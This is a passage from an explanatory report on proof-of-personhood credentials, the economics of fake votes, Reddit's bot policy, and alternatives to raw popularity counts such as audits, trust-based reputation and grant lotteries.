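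The Grid, a directory of cryptocurrency projects, says the Orb processes the images locally and doesn't store biometric data. But the system has to keep some protected form of each code, or it couldn't recognise a repeat visitor. Users must therefore trust the people who build and run it. Sites must trust them too, because a compromised Orb could enrol people who don't exist. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that publishing a device's designs makes it easier to inspect but doesn't fully settle whether a given device is safe.

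Proof of personhood can rely on checks that a state has already done for government documents. Many passports contain a chip with data that the issuing government has digitally signed. A phone can read the chip and confirm the signature, and an organisation can then issue one credential per passport. The organisation keeps a list of the passport numbers used, but doesn't have to record which credential went to which number.

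The EU Digital Identity Wallet also relies on a government's identity check. EU law requires every member state to offer one of these phone apps by the end of 2026. The holder can use it to prove a single fact to a website, such as being over 18, or to log in under a pseudonym. With either passports or wallets, sites have to trust governments not to invent citizens. The main weakness for counting is that some people can have more than one document, such as passports from two countries. Wallets can also prove a person's name, and a site may ask for it even when it only needs proof that the person is unique.

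Some systems rely on people vouching for others they know. In BrightID, users confirm their connections to people they know, and software looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously few links to everyone else. Proof of Humanity asks each applicant for a short video, a deposit and a vouch from an existing member. Anyone who spots a duplicate can challenge it and win the deposit. These systems need honest members, but not a government or an Orb. Adler and colleagues think vouching can be good evidence that someone exists but is weaker evidence that they hold only one credential, because a person with separate circles of friends may get one through each. Videos have also become weaker evidence now that AI can generate realistic ones.

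Bryan Ford, a computer scientist, proposed "pseudonym parties", which need neither documents nor biometrics. Everyone who wants a credential goes to one of many venues on the same day. The organisers close the doors at an agreed time and give each person one token as they leave. Nobody can collect a second token, because that would mean being in two places at once. This comes close to meeting Douceur's conditions, because everyone has exactly one body and all the tests happen at the same time. The scheme depends on organisers at every venue not handing out extra tokens, so people from elsewhere have to watch them. It also requires everyone to turn up in person again whenever the tokens expire, which is hard for people who are ill, at work or far from a venue.

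Device attestation is much more convenient. A chip in a phone signs a statement that a genuine device sent a request, sometimes after the owner has unlocked it with a face or fingerprint. The site has to trust the manufacturer, which Douceur had already identified as the hidden authority behind hardware keys. The main failure is that someone with 50 phones can pass as 50 people, because attestation shows only that there is a phone and perhaps a person holding it.

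### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues describe what a good system should achieve, and call the result a personhood credential, without endorsing any one of these designs. An issuer should give each person at most one credential. Neither the issuer nor any website should be able to trace the holder's use of it from site to site, even if they share their records.

Cryptography can meet these requirements, which seem to conflict because a site has to recognise someone who comes back for a second account without knowing who they are. Suppose Maya wants to vote on a recipe site.

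1. Maya enrols with an issuer, which checks that she hasn't done so before. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to its list.
2. When she joins the recipe site, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is "I hold a secret key that matches one of the public keys on the list". The site learns that she is on the list, but not which key is hers.
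3. Her phone also computes a code, called a nullifier, from her credential and the name of the site. The site stores the code.
4. If Maya tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same code, so the site can refuse. On a music site her phone would produce a different code, and nobody could tell from the two codes that they belong to the same person.

A site can also set a higher limit, such as three accounts per person. Adler and colleagues want several independent issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out. If a site accepts credentials from six issuers, Maya can get one from each, and her opinion could count six times. That would distort the count, but much less than a seller who controls 6,000 accounts could.

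Losing a phone creates a harder problem. If the issuer doesn't know which credential was Maya's, it can't cancel the old one when she asks for a replacement, so she might end up with two. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire quickly, so that someone who loses one just waits for the next.

Protecting privacy can also make cheats harder to catch. *World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business* (Salmon, 2026) reports that World redesigned its system in April 2026 to use one-time nullifiers. A site could use a separate code for each post to block a second vote on that post without linking a person's votes on different posts. But the site then couldn't look for the pattern StarScout used to find sellers' accounts on GitHub, which was the same accounts repeatedly starring the same projects.

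### Why false matches grow with enrolment

Every biometric system sometimes confuses two people. When a newcomer enrols, the system compares them with everyone already in it, so each existing member adds a small chance of a false match. If the chance is f for each comparison and N people have enrolled, the newcomer's chance of a wrongful rejection is

1 − (1 − f)^N,

which is close to N × f while that product is small. The table uses two assumed error rates.

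| People already enrolled | Chance of wrongful rejection if f is one in a billion | Chance if f is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 million | 1.8% | 0.002% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 0.1% |
| 8 billion | Over 99.9% | 0.8% |

An error rate of one in a billion would make the system useless for a population of a billion. The total number of wrongful rejections grows roughly with the square of enrolment. At an error rate of one in a trillion, about 160 people would have had a false match by the time the system reached 18 million members, and about 500,000 by the time it reached a billion.

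Using both eyes makes errors much rarer. If errors in the two eyes were independent, an error rate of one in a million for each would give one in a trillion for the pair. An operator can also require a closer match before rejecting anyone, but then more people who come back for a second credential will get one. That risk doesn't grow with enrolment, because catching these people depends only on comparing them with their own earlier record.

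A wrongly rejected person may find it hard to appeal, because they have to show that they have never enrolled. That claim is harder to check when the system carefully hides its members' identities.

### What 1,000 fake votes would cost

Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found Reddit upvotes on sale for $20 per 1,000. If every account needed a human credential, sellers would have to rent credentials from real people. The table shows what the accounts behind 1,000 votes would cost with credentials rented at $5 each, which is a guess, and with ordinary accounts at ten cents each. The cost depends on how many orders each account can fill before the site bans it.

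| Orders filled per account | Ordinary accounts | Rented credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $10 | $500 |
| 100 | $1 | $50 |

The credentials cost 50 times as much in every row. But if each one lasts 100 orders, the price of 1,000 votes rises only from $20 to about $69, which many buyers could still afford. The site would have to ban accounts quickly to make the price prohibitive.

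Bans also work better with credentials. A seller who loses an ordinary account can open another, but a banned credential always produces the same code, so the seller has to find another person. A seller who lost 1,000 credentials a month would need 12,000 new people a year.

Buying a few votes could still be worthwhile. Novaknown estimates that 20 upvotes, bought for about 40 cents, can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. Even if each vote required a new $5 credential, the 20 credentials would cost $100, which a company selling $500 mattresses might be willing to pay.

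Sellers may also find it cheaper to pay verified people for each click than to rent credentials. Adler and colleagues point out that people already solve CAPTCHAs on behalf of bots for a fraction of a cent. If a verified person would vote for five cents, 1,000 votes would cost $50, however good the credential system was.

### World's growth and its partners

World had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*. By late September the total was 16.9 million, and the goal was to reach 100 million within a year, according to Eightco (2025), a company that invests in World's cryptocurrency token. Growth then slowed sharply. Axios reported 17.9 million in April 2026, and in July Eightco reported that an Orb had verified just over 18 million of the 39 million people who had joined.

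World's original target was a billion people. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026) reports that World's developer, Tools for Humanity, began laying off staff in June. It suggests that growth may have been slow because people have to visit an Orb in person and don't want to hand over biometric data. World has also been shifting from attracting users with tokens to charging businesses for verification, according to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*.

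Only about 1.1 million of the people signed up in April were in North America, at most about 0.3% of the population of the US and Canada. If World's members used an American site at the same rate as everyone else, and the site counted only their votes, a post with 2,000 genuine likes would show about six.

The businesses that adopted or tested World ID in 2026 mostly use it for purposes other than counting. Axios lists Zoom for video calls, DocuSign for signatures, Tinder for dating profiles and the investment firm VanEck for checking employees. In October, Nusca reported that Bain Capital was adopting it too. Eightco lists Bain's cryptocurrency arm among World's investors. The use closest to counting is a tool that reserves concert tickets for verified people, which also depends on preventing one person from posing as many.

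The published results therefore cover enrolment and partnerships. The reports on World's partners don't include a before-and-after measure of fake likes, votes or reviews, and most partners don't run a public popularity count where this could be measured.

### What Reddit has done

Reddit would be a better test, because votes determine which posts its users see. In March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, discussed several ways to check that users are human. The lightest was Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint checks, according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*.

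The policy that Reddit announced on 25 March applies human verification only to suspicious accounts. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* lists this alongside three other measures: labels for permitted automated accounts, continued removal of spam, and better tools for reporting bots. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks would begin with methods built into people's devices, and that Reddit was considering alternatives including World ID.

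These checks may miss accounts that only vote. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* reports that Reddit looks for signs such as how quickly an account writes or posts, but an account that sells upvotes may never post anything. An account that is asked to verify can pass if a person completes the check on a phone. This shows that a person was present, but the same person could be running 30 other accounts. Reddit's rules still allow members to post text written by AI, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out who is voting.

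In November 2026, Novaknown reported that Reddit was still asking only suspected bots to prove that they were human. *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* (McKay, 2026) reports that Reddit has also announced it will become a "primarily logged-in experience". A login requirement limits what people can see without an account, but it doesn't show that each account belongs to a different person.

### Objections to proof of personhood

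Critics point out that people can rent out their credentials or have them stolen. If sites don't limit how often someone can use a credential, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, where people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI. They recommend regularly checking that the original holder still has the credential, or making credentials expire quickly. These measures make renting out a credential more work, since the holder has to keep coming back, but they won't stop someone who thinks the rent is worth it.

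Counting only verified people can bias the count, because those who can't get verified may well hold different opinions from those who can. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. Accepting several kinds of credential would reduce the bias. Biometrics can verify almost anyone who can get to a scanner, and vouching can work for people without papers. A site could also let everyone vote and show the verified total separately.

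Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects iris scans. Kenya suspended World's sign-ups in August 2023, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024, and Hong Kong's did the same that May after finding the collection unnecessary and excessive. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator barred World from paying people for scans, reasoning that payment could interfere with free consent. Adler and colleagues note that authorities elsewhere have lifted some restrictions. World's supporters argue that its encryption prevents even the company from reading the records. That answers part of the privacy objection, but it doesn't show that people who signed up for money understood what they were agreeing to.

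Issuers would also have a lot of power. A government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a company could decide which sites may use its system. An issuer could also corrupt the counts. If it secretly created 10,000 extra credentials, their votes would look like everyone else's, because the system hides who holds which credential. Adler and colleagues propose outside audits and competition between issuers. Competition limits the damage from a refusal, but it doesn't stop a dishonest issuer from creating fake credentials, so sites would also need to be able to drop an issuer they no longer trust.

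Many people worry about losing their anonymity. A well-designed credential doesn't reveal a name, and it is more private than uploading a passport, the common alternative. But Adler and colleagues warn that sites can still track people through their browsers, that dishonest sites might trick users into sending identity documents, and that people may speak less freely if they merely believe someone could identify them. People who refuse to verify might also find that others dismiss what they say. Because a ban follows the person, someone who breaks a site's rules by mistake can't start again with a new account.

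### What a verified person can still do

Even a perfect proof-of-personhood system would leave much fake engagement in place, because it comes from real people. The recruited reviewers on Amazon and the members of LinkedIn's engagement pods, for example, could all have passed an iris scan.

Verified people still copy one another, so information cascades can form even when every voter is real. Proof of personhood can confirm how many people voted, but not whether they formed their opinions independently.

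Proof of personhood would still be worth having. Getting 1,000 real people to cooperate takes more work than running a script, and more people might reveal the scheme. It helps most where one party now supplies most of the fake accounts, as with bot-driven votes or donations split among accounts to attract matching funds.

### AI agents acting for verified people

A verified person can also hand their account to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that sites may find this hard to detect after sign-up, though round-the-clock activity is one clue. They suggest that sites could accept agents openly if each agent came with proof that a verified person was responsible for it. If the agent misbehaved, the site could suspend that person's credential without learning their name.

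Companies have begun to build such systems. Crowdfund Insider reports that Browserbase, which provides web browsers for AI agents, gives agents with a World ID "verified traffic status", which lets them past bot-blocking measures. CMOtech describes a tool from the software company Vercel that lets developers require a person's involvement at a chosen step and records that involvement. The login company Okta is planning a product that would check whether there is a human behind an agent.

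Binding agents to people could make vote counts more reliable. If 500 agents belong to one person, they can share that person's code, and the site can count them as one vote. Without that link, the site would have to guess from their behaviour whether they had the same owner.

Views, plays and downloads are different because one person may legitimately generate many of them. An agent comparing vacuum cleaners for its owner might open 300 product pages in a minute. If its verified status gets it past the filter that would have removed those visits, the view counts become less informative. The site could avoid this by counting the people behind the visits or by counting agents separately.

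Agents could also change what a vote means. If someone returns a vacuum cleaner after using it for a month and their agent rates it on that basis, the rating is useful, and many owners would never have bothered to leave one themselves. If the agent bases its rating on existing reviews instead, it adds to the count without adding evidence.

Requiring a person to approve each rating an agent submits would help only if the person thought about each one. Someone who approves 200 ratings with one tap has proved that a person is present, but may not have an opinion about any of the products.

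## What can a decision-maker use instead of a raw count?

Someone who distrusts a raw count can check the accounts behind it, look for signals that are harder to fake, listen only to sources they have reason to trust, or have people read the work. Each of these takes more effort than glancing at a total and puts somebody at a disadvantage.

| Option | Main cost | What it resists | Who loses out |
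|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sample of the accounts | An hour or two | Cheap fake accounts, but not real people paid to click | Projects whose real users have sparse profiles |
| Use signals that are dearer to fake | Some research on each candidate | Bulk orders of likes or stars | New projects and neglected subjects |
| Weight opinions by trust from a chosen starting point | A record of who trusts whom | Fake accounts that nobody real has endorsed | Newcomers and outsiders |
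| Poll a random sample of known members | A survey | New fake accounts and organised voting | People who aren't members |
| Have a panel read the work | Many hours | Inflated counts, if reviewers don't see them | People whose ideas reviewers find strange |
| Draw lots above a quality bar | The reading needed to apply the bar | Lobbying over close calls | The best proposals, if they have to enter the draw |

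### Auditing the count

If 20 accounts in a random sample of 50 look fake, the estimated share of fakes is 40%, give or take 14 points. The margin comes from the usual 95% formula,

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.14.

The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of followers, so checking 50 accounts works as well for a million followers as for 2,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many accounts. The sample has to be random because sellers of fake followers often deliver an order within days, so the newest 50 accounts on a list could be nearly all fake when the rest are genuine.

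The 14-point margin of error covers only chance in which accounts were sampled, not mistakes in judging them. If the checker catches 80% of fakes but also flags 20% of real accounts, the correction formula for bot detectors lowers the 40% estimate to 33%. If the checker never flags a real account but misses half the fakes, the formula raises it to 80%.

To help with the first kind of mistake, the checker can also review 50 accounts from a similar project that had no reason to cheat, mixed in with the others so that the checker doesn't know which project each account belongs to. If only five of those 50 look fake, the gap between the projects is 30 percentage points, give or take 16, which is hard to explain by the checker being too harsh.

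Checking 50 accounts costs about $83 if each takes two minutes and the checker's time costs $50 an hour. A developer choosing a free package would do better to install the package than to run this audit. The audit is worth paying for if a sponsor is about to spend $10,000 for access to someone's followers and there is a one in five chance that 40% of them are fake, because the sponsor would otherwise overpay by $800 on average. On a $1,000 deal, the same risk costs $80, so the audit isn't worth $83.

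An audit is also useful only if its result could change the decision. If it estimates that 40% of stars are fake, give or take 14 points, a project with 12,000 stars has at least 5,500 genuine ones and still clears a 1,000-star threshold. A project with 1,500 stars has between 690 and 1,110 genuine ones, so the audit casts doubt on whether it clears the threshold. Platforms that practised authenticity disclosure would save outsiders much of this work.

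### Signals that cost more to fake

For software, better signals include the number of other packages that depend on a project, whether the same people still use it a year later, whether anyone pays for it, and whether outsiders contribute substantial code. Most packages with fake-star campaigns on GitHub had no other packages in the registry depending on them.

But they failed it when few people were awarding money based on the number of dependents. If a funder did, someone could publish 50 empty packages that each list their project as a requirement. Chatbots also make plausible code contributions easier to produce.

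Even payments can be cheap to fake. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where AI agents buy online services from one another's owners, usually for about a cent. A seller can pay itself from its own wallets and lose only a small fee. The paper cites an estimate that manipulating a typical seller's reputation cost $0.0027. A payment is good evidence only if whoever benefits from the signal really gives up the money.

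Costly signals also favour those who already have resources. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two researchers. One wants to study how AI news systems serve a small language and has no dataset. The other is studying an English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the second project more feasible, but if it always does, the lack of earlier research on the small language will keep that language poorly studied.

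### Counting from a trusted starting point

Another approach is to weight each person's opinion by who trusts them. A reputation function turns these links of trust into scores. It is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of links, so that swapping people's names makes no difference. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks, except trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. A raw count is symmetric, and so is PageRank, Google's original formula for ranking web pages. *MeritRank* (2022) also notes that PageRank doesn't withstand Sybil attacks.

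In a small endorsement graph, Ines and Jon each endorse Kim as a good developer and nobody endorses Lou, so any sensible ranking function puts Kim above Lou. Lou then opens three accounts and has two of them endorse the third, which now has as many endorsements as Kim.

Ines → Kim ← Jon

Fake 1 → Fake 3 ← Fake 2

The two halves of the network have the same shape, so a function that uses only the shape must give Fake 3 the same score as Kim. A more complicated network doesn't help, because Lou can copy all of it.

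Now suppose a grantmaker knows Ines and measures trust outwards from her. Kim gets some, because Ines endorsed her. Fake 3 gets none, because no chain of endorsements leads from Ines to any of Lou's accounts. This function isn't symmetric, because the scores depend on whom the grantmaker starts from. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which such functions resist Sybil attacks.

Maximum flow is one way to measure how much trust reaches an account. It treats each endorsement as a pipe of limited width. If Kim mistakenly endorses Lou with a strength of 1, Lou can open 1,000 accounts behind that endorsement, but any trust that reaches them has to come through a pipe of width 1, so none of them can score above 1. A grantmaker who wants to add up votes must also cap the accounts' combined score at 1. Otherwise each of them would count as 1, and Lou would have 1,000 votes.

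Ramji and colleagues tested a version of this on 66 million payments. To rate an unfamiliar seller for a buyer, their system starts from the sellers that buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at where else those customers spend money. An attacker therefore has to spend real money with honest sellers to look like a fellow customer. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a standard rule that counts shared customers. When a buyer next chose a new seller, the best version had ranked that seller first 23.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% for ranking by raw usage.

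The researchers did this work at Circle, which issues the digital dollars that most of these payments use, so the company has an interest in the result. The 20% also may not be much money, since the average buyer in the data spent about $37 in five months.

This method can't distinguish Fake 3 from an honest stranger. If nobody connected to Ines has endorsed a talented newcomer, the newcomer scores zero. Similarly, the system that Ramji and colleagues designed leaves sellers unrated if they have no connection to a buyer's network. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a result by Friedman and Resnick that explains why this is hard to avoid. When anyone can get a new name for free, people have to distrust newcomers, which is wasteful. The exception is a system where names are free but nobody can replace theirs. Verified-human voting is meant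 to meet that condition.

These methods also assume that real people rarely endorse fake accounts. The choice of starting point determines whose friends are counted, so a grantmaker should start from several people who don't know one another.

### Polls, panels and blind review

An open vote attracts people who want to influence it. A grantmaker can instead poll 100 people chosen at random from a list of known members, such as past grantees or paying subscribers. Accounts opened after the list closed can't take part, and a campaign can't choose who gets asked. If all 100 reply, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points. If only 20 reply, the result may be biased, because people with a friend among the candidates may be more likely to answer.

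A panel that reads the work doesn't need a count, but its judgments are noisy. Wang (2026) reviews the evidence in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, including an Australian competition in which 59% of the 620 winning grants would sometimes have lost with a different set of reviewers, and only 9% of the 2,705 applications would have won with every set.

Averaging independent scores reduces the noise. In another study that Wang cites, average scores predicted a funding board's decisions much better than any single reviewer's score did, with no material gain beyond four reviewers. The study didn't measure whether the research turned out well. Meetings may add little. When two panels discussed the same 65 proposals, they agreed with each other no more closely than the averages of their members' earlier scores did.

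Wang's own data suggest that scores carry some information even about rejected work. Among 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference turned down, those with the highest average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random selection. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than random. But citations are themselves a popularity signal, and Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the papers.

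Blind review can keep popularity counts from influencing reviewers, because the organiser removes applicants' names and can remove their follower counts too. AFIRE, a group of research funders that run experiments on their own methods, lists the Danish scheme Villum Experiment as using double-blind evaluation. Blinding is harder for software, because a reviewer who looks at the code on GitHub will see the name and the stars.

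Without counts, many people fall back on reputation and personal contacts. These are harder to buy in bulk, but they favour applicants who have connections or went to a prestigious university. A star count at least gives an unknown programmer a way to get noticed. Formal review doesn't remove such favouritism. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argue that reviewers' biases have a major influence on who gets grants, and that these biases matter more when only a few applicants can be funded.

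### Lotteries above a quality bar

Fang and Casadevall proposed that reviewers identify the strongest applications and then choose among them by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already introduced such a scheme in 2013, and funders in Switzerland, Germany, Austria and the UK have since tried versions of it. Some use the lottery sparingly. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* describes a trial in which the Swiss National Science Foundation drew lots for only 8 of 134 applications.

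A lottery doesn't pick better proposals, and the practical case for it rests more on saving time and limiting favouritism. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that a funder who knew exactly how reviewers err could always do at least as well by choosing the proposals it estimates to be best, though real funders don't know this. *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a Canadian panel that was discussing some excellent applications for the fourth or fifth time. A lottery lets reviewers leave such cases to chance.

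The British Academy has awarded its small research grants partly by lottery since 2022. According to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60% of applications pass the quality bar and enter the draw. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications rose by the same amount, from 13% to 19%, so the main change seems to be in who applied. Applications also rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round, and assessors still have to check every one. The Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out.

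*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes a German foundation that held its lottery before the review. In 2024, 6,033 people submitted a short outline, and the foundation drew 500 of them to write full proposals. A full proposal took an applicant and collaborators about 72 hours, compared with 11 for the outline. Luebber and colleagues estimate that this process cut the total cost by 68% compared with taking full proposals from everyone who would have written one. Women received about 47% of the awards, up from 38% in an earlier year, but the foundation had used first come, first served that year, so the comparison isn't with ordinary peer review. Applicants were evenly split on which system they preferred, and only 35% thought the lottery was fairer.

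Putting the lottery first also makes Sybil attacks easier, because someone who enters under ten names gets ten chances. If a quality bar comes first, each entry has to pass it, though chatbots have made passable proposals easier to write.

Funders are trying other ways to cope with the volume of applications. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, announced in September 2026 that it would limit applications to some schemes, have staff reject weak ones early, and interview applicants for riskier awards. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes that limits shift the work of choosing to universities, which may be less practised at it. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that one cybersecurity call used AI to reject half its applications before anyone had read them. After a backlash, the organisers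 agreed to reassess them all, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

### A small grantmaker with 200 applicants

Suppose a foundation has $200,000 for ten free software grants of $20,000 each and expects 200 applications. Having three reviewers spend an hour on each application would cost $30,000. The foundation could do the following instead.

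1. Before the call opens, use popularity to find candidates. Staff look through fast-growing projects and invite promising ones to apply. They also ask a random sample of past grantees which little-known tools they rely on. An invitation brings no advantage later, so a poor project with bought stars wastes about twenty minutes of reviewers' time.
2. Ask for two pages, one application per person, with links to the work and no stars, followers or downloads.
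3. Have two people read each application separately for ten minutes, and reject it only if both think it falls short. If each wrongly rejects a fifth of the good ones, and their mistakes are independent, both will do so only 4% of the time. This takes 67 hours.
4. Send the best 40 to four reviewers, who spend half an hour on each, try the software where they can, and submit scores out of ten before talking to one another. This takes 80 hours.
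5. Fund the top scorers, reject the lowest, and draw lots for the rest, with better odds for higher scores.
6. Spend two hours on each winner, confirming who they are and calling two of their users. Anyone who entered under several names should come to light here. If a winner fails, draw a replacement.

The whole process takes about 167 hours and costs $8,300, or 4% of the fund. The draw might look like this.

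| Average score | Finalists | Chance of a grant | Expected grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or above | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| 7.5 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 33% | 2 |
| 6.5 | 12 | 17% | 2 |
| 6 or below | 14 | 0% | 0 |

The sliding odds follow a design in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026). If one reviewer raises a score by one point, the finalist's average rises by a quarter of a point and the chance of a grant rises by about 8 percentage points. If everyone between 6 and 9 had equal odds, the same one-point increase could raise a finalist's chance from zero to 26%. Goldberg and colleagues found jumps of more than 30 percentage points when they applied existing lottery designs to real review data.

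To award exactly ten grants, staff can divide a line ten units long into one segment per finalist, each as long as that finalist's chance of a grant. They then pick a random point in the first unit and fund the finalist whose segment contains it, along with those found at one-unit steps from that point to the end of the line.

Popularity should carry no weight among the finalists. Four people have already examined each project, so a star count would add little to what they know. Counting stars would also give applicants a reason to cheat. If a high count were worth even a quarter of a point, it would add about $1,700 to the expected value of an application, while buying 1,000 stars can cost $100.

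This procedure still favours applicants who have working software and users who answer the phone. The foundation could set aside one of the ten grants for applicants who have neither yet, and judge them on the idea alone.
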